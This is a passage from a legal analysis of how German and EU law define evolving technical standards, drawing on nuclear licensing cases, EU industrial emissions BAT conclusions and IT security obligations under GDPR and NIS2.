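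The manufacturer had also argued that it did not know of the problem. It received a Federal Highway Research Institute report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults only on 3 August 2000, after the car's first registration in March of that year. The judges held that the test is whether the knowledge was objectively accessible when the company put the car on the market, even if the company did not have it. The manufacturer has to prove that the knowledge was not accessible. The company had recalled the previous version in 1999 because of the same general danger, and its mistaken belief that new software had cured the problem did not make that danger undiscoverable. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to Jena for the missing findings, so the judgment did not establish that the car was defective.

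### How much a producer must know

The objective test of knowledge has a European source. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers liable without fault, but gives them a defence if they can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when they put the product into circulation. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act, the defence instead depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this excused companies that had taken the usual precautions of their industry.

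In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997, case C-300/95), the European Court of Justice held that the Directive refers to the state of knowledge without restriction, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than to the practices and safety standards of the producer's own sector. The law presumes that the producer is informed of this knowledge, but the knowledge must have been accessible at the time.

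The court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had written in his opinion that it would be unrealistic, for example, to expect a European producer to know of a study by a researcher in Manchuria that had appeared only in Chinese, in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. He also thought that one isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable, even if most researchers disagreed. At the lowest tier, by contrast, a lone dissenting opinion has no effect.

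Britain nevertheless won the case. Its Act placed the burden of proof on the producer and put no limit on the knowledge that counts, and the Commission could not cite any British judgment that had applied the clause as leniently as it feared. Under the ruling, the defence therefore has a strict meaning, but countries have some freedom in how they word it.

### Keeping up after the licence

The defence in liability law depends on the knowledge available on the day the product goes on the market. Producers must still watch their products afterwards and react to dangers that come to light, as the Federal Court of Justice reminded the court in Jena. A nuclear power station runs for decades on one operating licence, so its precautions can fall far behind current knowledge.

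Parliament added section 7d to the Atomic Energy Act in 2010 to deal with this. As the state of science and technology advances, the operator of a power reactor must implement safety measures that are "developed, suitable and appropriate" and that make more than a minor contribution to further precaution against risks to the public. This duty is additional to the licensing requirement and applies without an order from the authority. If researchers found a better way to cool a damaged core and a supplier turned it into working equipment, an operator could not justify ignoring it on the ground that the permit did not mention it.

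The wording of section 7d is less strict than that of the licensing clause. "Developed" means that someone has already produced the measure, so an operator does not have to take a precaution that science shows would help but no one can build. "Appropriate" leaves room to weigh the effort against the gain in safety. Under the four tests, the operator has to follow knowledge at the level of the highest tier but only has to install measures that would count as usable under the middle tier.

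In the worst cases, the authority can impose new conditions on an existing licence under section 17 of the Act, and it must revoke the licence if people are in considerable danger and new conditions cannot remedy this within a reasonable time. Germany's last three power reactors shut down in April 2023, so section 7d now has little practical use there. But it shows how a legislator can require continuous improvement from licence holders without making every new scientific finding a reason to close the plant.

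## Who decides when the experts disagree or nobody knows?

Under the standard of the state of science and technology, an authority has to follow the latest findings, but there is often no agreed finding on the questions that matter most for safety. In Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court left the executive to decide which risks are acceptable, but did not settle how closely other courts may check the executive's decisions. A lawsuit over a nuclear power station that was planned at Wyhl but never built settled that question.

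### Two courts study a steel vessel

The state of Baden-Württemberg issued the first partial permit for Wyhl in January 1975. Opponents occupied the site a month later, and neighbours and nearby municipalities sued. Much of the argument was about the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a pipe breaks, emergency pumps can replace the lost water. If the vessel itself bursts, the pumps cannot keep the core covered, and flying pieces of steel might break through the building meant to keep the radioactivity in.

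The administrative court in Freiburg annulled the permit on 14 March 1977 because the applicant had not planned burst protection, a concrete shell around the vessel strong enough to hold it together. The judges did not think a burst was likely, but they reasoned that nobody could rule it out and that it would be a national catastrophe, so the necessary precautions included the shell.

The higher administrative court in Mannheim heard the appeal, questioned many experts, and reversed the judgment on 30 March 1982. It found that good steel, careful manufacture and regular inspection made a burst so improbable that the plant did not need the shell. The two courts had examined the same engineering and reached opposite answers, and each had assumed that judges should decide the question.

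The Federal Administrative Court rejected that assumption on 19 December 1985 (7 C 65.82). It let the permit stand, but its reasoning remained relevant after the project ended. A later letter from Hesse's higher administrative court summarises that reasoning, and is reprinted in a brief by Rülle-Hengesbach (2008), a lawyer for neighbours of the Biblis reactor. According to the letter, the law makes the executive responsible for evaluating scientific disputes and estimating risk on that basis. A court that later reviews the permit may not substitute its own evaluation.

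### What a court may still check

Lawyers call this the executive's functional reservation (*Funktionsvorbehalt*). It is the best-known German example of a margin of assessment, the room a court leaves an authority to settle technical or scientific questions itself. The fullest recent statement of it is in the Federal Administrative Court's 2012 judgment on a store for spent fuel, *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung; Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen aus dem Kernkraftwerk Unterweser im dazugehörigen Standortzwischenlager*.

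The authority alone is responsible for investigating and weighing the risk, including deciding how much risk people have to accept. The court checks whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology on the day it decided. If so, the court can only check whether the authority was arbitrary in judging its assumptions to be cautious enough. The judges limit their review in this way because they hold that somebody has to take political responsibility for an estimate of risk, and judges cannot.

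In return, the authority must consider every scientifically tenable finding and may not rely only on what engineers have learned from experience. Where knowledge has gaps, it must consider protective measures based on "merely theoretical" reflections and calculations, and it must make conservative assumptions to compensate for the uncertainty.

Suppose most laboratories think that cracks in a certain steel grow by one millimetre a year, but one respected group has measured three. The authority can't simply adopt the majority view. If it schedules inspections often enough to catch the faster crack, a court will not ask which laboratory is right. But a court can annul the permit if the authority never looked at the dissenting measurements, and it can do so without any knowledge of steel.

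Neighbours who bring a claim also have to support their objections with arguments, because a court need not call expert witnesses for each one. It first discusses an objection with the parties, and it takes evidence only when a party's arguments make the authority's assumptions look refutable. By then the neighbours have usually had to pay for their own expert.

### Guidelines that bind a court

The neighbours at Wyhl also disputed the radiation doses that people would receive from the plant's exhaust air and waste water. Calculating such a dose requires assumptions about where people live, what they eat and how much of their food comes from nearby fields. The authority had used a Federal Interior Ministry guideline that fixed such assumptions.

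German administrative guidelines normally instruct officials but do not bind judges, who interpret the statute for themselves. The Federal Administrative Court held, however, that this guideline made an open statutory standard concrete and therefore bound the courts within the limits the statute sets. This follows from the functional reservation, because if the executive may settle a scientific question for one plant, it may also settle it in advance for all of them.

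Such a guideline binds a court more strongly than a private rulebook, which loses its presumption of reflecting accepted practice once that practice has changed. A neighbour challenging a ministry's guideline has to show that newer knowledge has overtaken it, that it exceeds the statute's limits, or that it was not written with a case like his in mind. Courts later gave the same status to the technical instructions on air quality and noise.

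In 1991, however, the European Court of Justice held that Germany had not properly implemented an EU directive on sulphur dioxide, because it had put the limit values into its instructions on air quality (C-361/88). People could not be certain that these instructions bound everyone, so they could not be sure of their rights.

### The aircraft that the authority left out

On 28 November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a storage building for spent fuel beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear power station. The licence allowed the operator to keep up to 80 casks there for forty years, behind concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. A man who lived about six kilometres away sued in February 2004. He argued that the authority had not properly considered the risk that terrorists would fly a hijacked airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

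The court in Schleswig dismissed his claim in 2007. The Federal Administrative Court sent the case back in 2008, because neighbours can demand protection against attacks that are too likely to count as residual risk. The authority had conceded in its licence that a deliberate aircraft crash, though not probable, could not be excluded in principle.

The authority had studied such a crash, but only with aircraft that were already flying. It left out the Airbus A380, then the largest airliner under development, which was not yet in service. The Federal Administrative Court ruled on the same omission in 2012, in a suit by two dairy farmers against the storage facility at the Unterweser nuclear power station. The authority had argued that a crash with an A380 was even less likely than with other aircraft, since few would fly and nobody knew their routes. It also said that reliable design data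 were missing and that the results for other aircraft suggested radiation would stay well below the evacuation threshold. The lower court had found that these reasons, taken together, were not arbitrary. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed and held that an authority must include a foreseeable development if it has enough data for a rough assessment.

When the Brunsbüttel case came up again, the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the higher administrative court in Schleswig, reviewed what was publicly known about the A380 in November 2003. Lufthansa had ordered fifteen of the aircraft two years earlier, and Airbus planned to deliver some of them from Hamburg, near the store. Popular magazines had printed the aircraft's weight and fuel capacity and the position of the tanks in the wings. An expert for the authority replied that a detailed impact calculation required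 the distribution of mass along the aircraft, which was not yet known. The judges said that a rough estimate would have been enough and that the published figures allowed one.

The authority could point to one sentence in which a working group of its reactor safety commission wrote that a larger aircraft's impact would last longer and cover a wider area, and so put less load on the building. That may be correct, but the judges held that the sentence was a reason for skipping the investigation and could not replace it.

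During the hearing on 18 June 2013, the authority's representative put on record a formal decision that the store needed no protection against an A380. An authority may repair a gap during the lawsuit if it investigates the suspicion and issues a decision on the result. Despite this decision, the court annulled the licence the next day.

The functional reservation worked against the authority here. Because judges may not weigh nuclear risks, they also may not fill a gap in the authority's inquiry with their own, or guess that the authority would have reached the same result anyway. It was therefore enough that the gap concerned the claimant's protection and was more than academic, and he did not have to show that an A380 would have broken a cask.

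On 8 January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand and found nothing wrong with the lower court's view on armour-piercing weapons. In an answer printed by the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (the state parliament), the state government stressed that no court had found the store insufficiently protected. The judges had found that the authority had not investigated and assessed the risks well enough. In *Die Aufhebung der Genehmigung für das Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel und die Konsequenzen* (2015), the environmental group BUND demanded new licences, with proof of protection against terrorism, for every such store in the country.

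The casks at Brunsbüttel stayed where they were because there was nowhere to take them. According to another paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the state's nuclear regulator ordered the operator on 16 January 2015 to obtain licensed storage without delay and to report every three months. In *The situation at the storage facility at Brunsbüttel*, the federal office for nuclear waste (BASE) complained in 2020 that it was still waiting for complete application documents. In late 2024 its licensing page, *On-site interim storage facility Brunsbüttel (Schleswig-Holstein)*, still listed no effective licence.

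Parliament responded in 2021 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The Act now contains the functional reservation for protection against sabotage and terrorism, along with the idea that operators and the police share this task. The reservation had previously rested on case law. German constitutional law guarantees people effective protection by the courts, and the Federal Constitutional Court had said in 2011 that an authority normally needs a basis in statute before it can have the last word. The Schleswig court had noticed this gap but left open whether the reservation needed adjusting, and the amendment closed it. The authority still has a duty to investigate, so it should still lose in court if it ignores a foreseeable aircraft.

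### When no method exists

Nuclear law deliberately gives the authority the final decision. Statutes in other fields don't do this, but the authority still has to decide questions that science can't answer. The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this situation in a dispute about birds.

German law forbids killing protected animals, and an authority must refuse a permit for a wind turbine that significantly raises the risk of killing them. Authorities refused permits to two companies because they expected red kites to fly into the blades. The administrative courts reviewed this prediction only in part. They said that ecologists had no generally recognised method for counting the birds or estimating collisions, so the authority had a "prerogative of assessment". The companies complained that this denied them effective legal protection.

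The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 23 October 2018* (2018) dismissed both complaints as inadmissible. The companies now claimed that a recognised method existed, but they should have said so in the lower courts, where experts could have tested the claim. The judges also explained what a court must do when no such method exists.

The court must first examine the matter as far as existing knowledge allows. Whether a recognised method exists is a question of fact, which the court reviews fully. If one method has prevailed and others are no longer tenable, the authority has to use it. If several remain tenable, the court checks that the authority's method is among them and addresses any objections to the authority's premises and conclusions. It also checks for procedural errors, wrong facts and irrelevant motives. The court may rely on the authority's assessment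 only after these checks, and only if it finds the assessment plausible. It need not commission new research, and a second guess by judges, who know less about the subject than the authority does, would be no more likely to be right.

This resembles Wyhl, but Schröder's *Auswirkungen ökologischer Erkenntnisdefizite auf die verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolle* points out that the legal ground is different. The Constitutional Court did not accept that the administration has its own assessment power here. The limit on review is purely factual. The statute has not moved any decision from the court to the authority, and full review returns once ecologists agree on a method. By contrast, a margin of assessment in the strict sense needs a statutory basis and does not shrink when knowledge grows. The order also left one part of the question to the courts. Ecologists assess how many birds are likely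 to die, but how large an increase in risk is "significant" is a legal judgement.

The judges held that parliament may, in the short term, expect science to catch up. If the gap persists in an area that affects basic rights, parliament may not leave authorities and courts to improvise indefinitely, because private experts would then steer state decisions without any control and the law would mean different things in different places. Parliament must ensure that someone sets standards, for example by creating an expert body, or at least give authorities a rule for choosing among tenable opinions. It did something like this for wind power in 2022. An annex to the Federal Nature Conservation Act now fixes distances between turbines and nests, with an innermost zone of 500 metres for the red kite. Everyone now uses the same figures, although the biology is no more certain than before.

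### How the EU courts do it

In the German cases, the courts start from full review and ask what justifies an exception. The EU courts, which will also hear challenges to AI Office decisions, normally review an EU institution's complex technical or scientific assessments only to see whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded them. They compensate by closely examining how the institution reached its decision.

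The leading case concerns an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich imported from Japan. The university wanted the exemption from customs duty for scientific instruments, but the Commission refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent microscope. In 1991 the European Court of Justice declared the decision invalid (C-269/90), without needing to decide which microscope was better. The court said that the more freedom an institution has in its assessment, the more important the procedural guarantees become. The institution must examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the case, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information, but the group lacked people who knew the fields in which the university would use the instrument.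 Nobody had heard the university either.

In *Pfizer* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the Council's ban on virginiamycin, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health. Farmers mixed the antibiotic into feed to make animals grow faster, and the Council feared that this would breed bacteria resistant to related human medicines. Pfizer, which made the substance, had sued to overturn the ban.

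The court held that the institutions could act before a risk was certain, but only if it was not purely hypothetical and they had first made as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could also depart from the committee's opinion, because a committee of scientists has no democratic responsibility. But they had to give specific reasons, of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion they rejected. An institution without its own scientists can hardly write such reasons, so in practice it will follow its advisers unless other advisers contradict them.

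German and EU judges therefore check much the same things. The main difference is that German courts, unlike EU courts, defer to the authority only if the legislator has permitted it or existing knowledge cannot settle the question.

### Is the deference justified?

The best argument for leaving the decision to the ministry is the history of Wyhl. The courts in Freiburg and Mannheim both examined the reactor vessel seriously, and the outcome depended on which court ruled last. If courts had kept that role, a reactor's safety would have rested on whichever experts made the better impression at the hearing. A ministry can employ specialists, compare plants and correct itself, and voters can remove the minister. The order on the red kites adds the more modest point that where nobody knows the answer, a second opinion from a court gives the citizen no extra protection.

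The claim that deference saves time is less convincing. The man at Brunsbüttel waited almost eleven years for a final decision, even though the courts did not have to judge the physics.

The argument from expertise also assumes that the authority has enough expertise of its own. Wolf doubted this even before the Wyhl judgment, in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht*, a 1984 article on the Constitutional Court's environmental rulings. Of the around 400 sets of rules he counted for nuclear technology, only about a dozen were legal provisions, and those dealt mostly with procedure. The thresholds that decided how safe a plant had to be came from advisory commissions and standards committees in which reactor makers and electricity companies had strong influence. Authorities without enough specialists of their own turn to the same circles for advice. If Wolf is right, a court that defers to the authority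 is in effect deferring to the industry, and the voters' control over the minister does not extend to the people who set the thresholds.

Rülle-Hengesbach, writing as an advocate for one side, describes a case of this kind. She says that when the Hesse ministry refused to shut down Biblis B, it adopted its outside expert's assessment wholesale and expressly declined to make its own inquiries. By her account, that expert had worked on the plant since the project began. An internal note from 2005 had recorded that the reactor "of course" did not meet the current state of science and technology. She concludes that the ministry had no scientific dispute left to evaluate, only the legal question of what followed from agreed facts, and courts owe no deference on legal questions. Closure does not follow directly from the note, since German law did not require an old plant to match a new one in every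 respect. But her main point seems right and fits the purpose of the Wyhl rule, whose margin protects an evaluation that the authority has actually made.

Udo Di Fabio, a constitutional lawyer cited in the 2012 Unterweser judgment, holds that an authority with a margin of judgment owes more than usual in return: a traceable inquiry, qualified experts, and documented data and reasons. The judges agreed in general, but would not annul a licence merely because the reasoning was missing from the file, since the court can still question the officials and their experts. That is generous to the authority, because reasons first given in court may have been made up after the decision.

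The Federal Administrative Court was firmer about secrecy. Much of the evidence on terrorist attacks is classified. The lower court had treated the withheld documents as irrelevant and dismissed the farmers' objections as too vague, even though claimants cannot explain exactly what is wrong with a calculation they have never seen. The Federal Administrative Court held that this approach reduced judicial review to a plausibility check, which the constitutional guarantee of legal protection does not allow. If withheld papers matter, a special panel of judges has to examine whether the state may keep them back.

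The neighbour at Brunsbüttel did not need the classified files, because the information the authority had overlooked had been published in magazines. An outsider can find a gap in an inquiry and a judge can understand it, but a bad estimate in a complete file will usually survive a court challenge. How much this protects neighbours depends on how much of the relevant knowledge is public. A good deal is public about the strength of steel or the size of an airliner. If the only measurements belong to the company that wants the permit, a court can still ask whether the authority obtained them, but the neighbour has no evidence with which to dispute them.

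## How does EU industrial emissions law settle what the best technique is?

Under EU law on industrial pollution, officials, companies and environmental groups compare measurements from many plants in the same industry and agree on what the better ones achieve. They turn this into numbers that authorities throughout the EU must use when they write permits. A plant's neighbours therefore do not have to find the evidence themselves. The AI Act does not have comparable numbers for "state of the art".

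*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, covers refineries, steelworks, cement kilns, tanneries and other large plants. Their operators need a permit and must apply the "best available techniques", or BAT.

### Best, available and techniques

Article 3(10) of the Directive first defines "best available techniques" in general terms, as "the most effective and advanced stage in the development of activities" that shows particular techniques are suitable in practice as a basis for emission limits. It then defines each word of the term.

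"Techniques" includes both the equipment and the way a company designs, builds, maintains, runs and dismantles the plant. A foundry that buys an excellent filter and never cleans it is therefore not using the best technique.

An "available" technique is one developed on a scale that allows the industry to use it "under economically and technically viable conditions", taking its costs and advantages into account. As in the German Immission Control Act, one company's finances do not decide the question. The technique can come from anywhere, as long as the operator can reasonably obtain it. Under the original 2010 text, a technique could count as available even if nobody in the operator's own country used or made it. Under the current text, it can count even if nobody in the EU does.

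"Best" means most effective in achieving a high level of protection for the environment as a whole. The phrase "as a whole" matters because reducing one kind of pollution can increase another. Washing sulphur out of smoke, for example, produces waste water. Cost plays no part in this definition, so a low price cannot make a dirty process the best one, though a very clean process can still fall outside the standard if the industry cannot afford it.

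Annex III lists twelve criteria for choosing among techniques. They include comparable processes that operators have tried successfully on an industrial scale, changes in scientific knowledge, when plants started up and how long a technique takes to introduce. The German Immission Control Act uses a similar list for its own definition in section 3(6).

The four tests that separate the German tiers put BAT in the middle tier, as does the Justice Ministry's handbook. BAT is not defined by what most operators do, a technique is proven by success at industrial scale, cost counts, and nobody has to install a technique that does not exist. Article 18 adds a duty based on harm rather than on available techniques. If BAT is not enough to meet a legal quality standard for the air or water around a plant, the authority must write additional measures into the permit.

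### From measurements to permits

Practitioners call the procedure the Seville process, after the city where a bureau of the Commission's Joint Research Centre runs it. It covers one industry at a time. A technical working group brings together experts from the member states, the industry, environmental organisations and the Commission. They collect data from operating plants on emissions, raw materials, water, energy, waste and costs. Each emission figure needs reference conditions and an averaging period, because a plant with low average emissions over a year may have had very high emissions on some days.

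The group then works out which techniques the good performers use and what those plants emit in normal operation. Suppose thirty boilers have the same kind of exhaust cleaning, and their yearly averages for one pollutant run from 60 to 210 units. The group might find that the boilers above 150 have worn-out equipment, leave them out, and propose a range of 60 to 150. The legal name for such a range is "emission levels associated with the best available techniques". Setting the upper end takes judgement, because someone has to decide which plants are good examples.

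The group's findings go into a long reference document, called a BREF, which describes the techniques in use, current emissions, the candidates for BAT and emerging techniques. A forum of the same kinds of parties gives an opinion on the draft, and that opinion is public.

Up to this point the procedure is an exchange of information. The binding part is the BAT conclusions, a shorter text that the Commission takes from the reference document and submits to a committee. Only member states sit on the committee, so industry and environmental groups have no vote. If a qualified majority approves, the Commission adopts the conclusions as a formal decision.

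National authorities then have four years from publication to reconsider the permits of existing plants in that industry and make sure the plants comply. They must set limits that keep emissions within the range in normal operation, but may not prescribe a particular technology. An operator can choose a technique that the conclusions never mention if it protects the environment equally well. This is nearly the reverse of the presumption for German gas installations, which an operator can usually rely on if it follows the association's method. Where no conclusions cover an activity, the authority has to determine BAT itself from the criteria in Annex III, after consulting the operator.

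This process takes years. The Directive, as revised in 2024, limits the exchange of information to four years per document and sets a goal of reviewing each document every eight years. If adopting the conclusions takes another year and the last permits take the full four years allowed, a technique that already worked when the group first met may not bind the slowest plants until about nine years later.

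### Nitrogen oxides from coal

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures. They irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A power station can reduce them by using burners that control how fuel and air mix, or by injecting ammonia into the hot gas to turn them into nitrogen and water. The most effective common method, selective catalytic reduction, injects ammonia and then passes the gas over a catalyst.

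The conclusions for large combustion plants, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017), list these techniques and the conditions under which each is practicable. They also set ranges for the yearly average, in milligrams per standard cubic metre of dry flue gas. The ranges for pulverised-fuel boilers with a heat input of at least 300 megawatts are as follows.

| Fuel | New plant | Existing plant |
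|---|---|---|
| Coal | 65–85 | 65–150 |
| Lignite | 50–85 | below 85 to 175 |

The ranges for existing plants do not apply to those that run fewer than 1,500 hours a year. According to the decision, lignite plants can reach the lower end of the ranges with a catalyst.

A plant's position within the range can make a large difference to its total emissions. A large coal-fired station that releases 15 billion standard cubic metres of flue gas in a year would emit 2,250 tonnes of nitrogen oxides at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 975 tonnes at 65 milligrams. Both concentrations are within the range for existing plants.

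The numbers mean little without a rule for measuring them, because an operator could lower any concentration by blowing extra air into the chimney. The decision therefore converts every reading to a fixed oxygen content, which is 6% for solid fuels:

corrected value = measured value × (21 − 6) / (21 − measured oxygen in %)

Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen, so a high oxygen reading indicates dilution. If the instrument shows 130 milligrams at 9% oxygen, the corrected value is 130 × 15/12, or 162.5. The plant therefore exceeds the limit of 150, although its uncorrected reading was below it.

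Annex V of the Directive separately sets a fixed limit for large coal and lignite plants, generally 200 milligrams. This is a minimum standard, and the Commission cannot tighten it by its own decision. The BAT conclusions set levels well below it without any amendment of the Directive.

An authority can let a plant exceed the BAT range under the derogation in Article 15(5), which was Article 15(4) until the 2024 revision. The operator must show that the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make compliance cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. For example, an old coal plant might have no room for a catalyst unless its owner rebuilt half the boiler house. If the work cost €120 million and the cleaner air was worth €15 million, the authority could allow 190 milligrams. It could not exceed the Annex V limit or allow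 significant pollution, and it would have to record its reasons in an annex to the permit.

Since 2024, another annex has set out how to make this calculation. The operator has to subtract any savings from the cost and may not include wider social or economic costs, such as lost jobs in the region. The authority must check the figures against other sources, including equipment suppliers and plants that have recently installed the technique. It must reassess the derogation at least every four years.

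### Poland against the Commission

The committee voted on the combustion plant conclusions on 28 April 2017. Twenty member states voted in favour and eight, including Poland, voted against. Approval required at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The twenty represented 65.14%, roughly 700,000 people more than required in a union of some 510 million.

Poland sued for annulment. Its second and third complaints were that the ranges for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data and were disproportionate. Two more complaints concerned an exemption for engines on certain islands. The court decided the case on a different complaint, about how the states had voted.

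Until 2014 each state had a fixed number of votes. Poland had 27 and Germany had 29, although Germany has more than twice as many inhabitants. During a transition period that ended on 31 March 2017, any state could ask for a vote under the old rules. Poland asked on 30 March, but the Commission refused because the vote would take place after the period had ended.

In *Poland v Commission*, the EU General Court sided with Poland on 27 January 2021. It reasoned that a right to request the older voting rules until the last day would mean little if the vote also had to take place by then, and that the Commission could have avoided those rules by scheduling the meeting later. The conclusions would have failed under the older rules. A breach of voting rules leads to annulment whether or not it harmed the claimant, so the court annulled the decision without examining Poland's other complaints.

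No court therefore ruled on whether the data were representative. Poland would probably have found that argument harder to win, because EU judges are cautious when they review complex technical assessments.

The power stations still had to meet the limits, because the court kept the decision in effect for up to twelve months. It did so because an immediate gap would have led to different permit conditions across the EU and worked against environmental protection. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, pointed out in *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* (2021) that operators still had to comply by 17 August 2021.

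The Commission appealed, but an appeal does not suspend a judgment. It therefore put the conclusions to the committee again under the old voting rules. By then the United Kingdom had left the EU, and this time the committee approved them. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021), dated 30 November, re-adopted the conclusions unchanged, so the limits for the plants would be the same whether or not the appeal succeeded. The new decision was to lapse if the appeal succeeded, since the 2017 decision would then be valid after all.

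### The revision of 2024

Before the revision, an authority only had to keep emissions from exceeding the range, so a permit could allow a coal plant 150 milligrams even if its catalyst could bring emissions down to 80. The amending *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the authority to set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve by applying BAT. The operator must assess the whole range, analyse whether the plant could meet the strict end and demonstrate the best overall performance the plant can reach. The operator can still argue that going from 80 to 65 would take so much ammonia that more of it would escape from the chimney, because the assessment also covers effects on other parts of the environment.

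The revision also gives more attention to "emerging techniques", meaning novel ones that, if developed commercially, would protect the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well at lower cost. Operators still don't have to use them, but those who try them can get more time to comply. An authority may exempt a plant from the BAT limits for up to 30 months while the operator tests such a technique. It may also allow six years to comply instead of four if the plant will then meet the lower emission levels that the conclusions associate with an emerging technique. For a deep transformation of the whole plant, it may allow up to eight years.

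As Halstenberg complained, German building law gives new methods little chance to be proven in use. The revised Directive allows operators to gain such experience with new techniques.

A new innovation centre, INCITE, collects information on novel techniques and assesses how mature they are and how well they perform. The Commission must take the centre's findings into account when it plans and revises reference documents. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, advises companies to follow the centre's publications to anticipate future requirements. The revision also requires the maximum fine for the most serious infringements to be at least 3% of the operator's annual turnover in the EU, and it lets people claim compensation if an infringement has harmed their health.

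Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revision into national law. The European Commission has proposed limited amendments to several environmental directives, including this one, and has left open whether more will follow. It is too early to measure the effect of the strict-end rule, because authorities normally review an existing permit only when new conclusions for the industry appear.

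### How good are the numbers?

The procedure's main advantage is that it starts from existing plants. An operator who says that 150 milligrams is impossible has to explain why other boilers of the same kind achieve it. The Kalkar court saw the dispute among engineers as the difficulty of the middle tier. The Seville process also holds that dispute once for the whole industry, with the industry's critics present, and produces a written result. An inspector can compare a permit with the table without knowing much about combustion, and a company can look up its duty years before it has to comply.

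A range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end lets two authorities treat identical plants very differently. The legislator evidently thought too many permits ended up at the lenient end, since it added the new rule. The ranges also depend on political support as well as measurement. In the 2017 vote, governments with many coal plants could have blocked them with slightly more support, although the measurements would have been the same.

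The most obvious weakness is that the process is slow. The forum gave its opinion on the combustion plant document on 20 October 2016, publication followed ten months later, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. When the Commission re-adopted the conclusions in November 2021, it used values that experts had settled at least five years earlier. That delay is tolerable for boilers, which run for decades. In a field where the leading products change several times a year, a document with an eight-year review cycle would be obsolete before anyone had to comply with it.

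The dependence on operators' data is harder to judge. Emissions figures can be checked because permits require plants to monitor their emissions, and authorities must publish the results they hold, online and free of charge. An operator who gave the working group false figures would risk being contradicted by its own records. Costs and process details are much harder for outsiders to verify. Companies also have little reason to volunteer unusually good results, which could lead to a stricter range for everyone, including themselves.

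The 2024 revision makes more information available to officials but keeps much of it from other participants. Confidential business data normally go only to the Commission and to public employees who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Environmental groups and industry associations receive an anonymised version, unless anonymising the data would prevent an effective exchange of information, in which case they can see the original after signing an agreement too. An environmental group may therefore know that one boiler in the sample reached 60 milligrams but be unable to find out which one or ask its operators how they did it.

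## How does IT security law decide which defences are state of the art?

IT security laws also require the "state of the art", but there the standard has to change as attackers learn, as well as when engineering improves. A computer's defences can stop working even though nobody has touched them, while a catalyst in a power station keeps removing nitrogen oxides as long as the operator maintains it.

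### Defences that fail without changing

A careful website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the list has to guess passwords, scramble each guess and look for a match. Many websites used the hash function MD5, published in 1992. Trying all of the roughly 2.8 trillion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters and digits was slow on the computers of the time, but a good graphics card can now test more than 100 billion MD5 guesses a second and finish in under half a minute. A website that has used MD5 correctly since 1995 has therefore lost nearly all the protection it started with.

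Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, revises its cryptography guideline every year. The guideline used to accept 2,000-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method, and now recommends at least 3,000 bits. Other guidance is not revised, though BSI's *Technische Leitlinie für organisationsinterne Telekommunikationssysteme mit erhöhtem Schutzbedarf*, on internal phone systems, at least carries a notice that it reflects the state of technology up to August 2014.

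Old defences can still be effective. BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority for private companies, advises regular review but says that classic measures remain decisive even when attackers use AI. For example, a tested backup lets a company recover from an attack that encrypts its files, however the attacker got in.

### What the clauses add to the phrase

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk, "taking into account" the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. It applies to "controllers", which decide why and how to use the data, and to "processors", which handle it for them. After considering the state of the art, an organisation may still choose something less when little is at stake. A chess club that holds forty names and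 email addresses does not need a hospital's login system. A hospital deciding whether to buy a few hundred login devices has to weigh their price against the harm to patients if their records leak.

Article 32 also lists a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. Article 25, on data protection by design, applies both when a controller plans its processing and during it. The website with MD5 would fall short under either provision, because a choice that was sound in 1995 is not necessarily adequate in later years.

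NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. When they choose security measures, Article 21 requires them to consider the state of the art, relevant European and international standards, and cost. They must also consider their size, their exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. Every organisation's measures must cover ten areas, including backups, supplier security, encryption and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password).

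For cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, social networks and some other digital businesses, the Commission turned the ten areas into detailed requirements in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The annex still uses the open phrase "state of the art" in places. For example, companies must use state-of-the-art authentication methods "to the extent feasible" and consider the state of the art in cryptography when they review their encryption policy. If a company decides that a requirement with a qualifier such as "to the extent feasible" does not suit it, it must record its reasons in a way that others can follow, which gives inspectors something to check.

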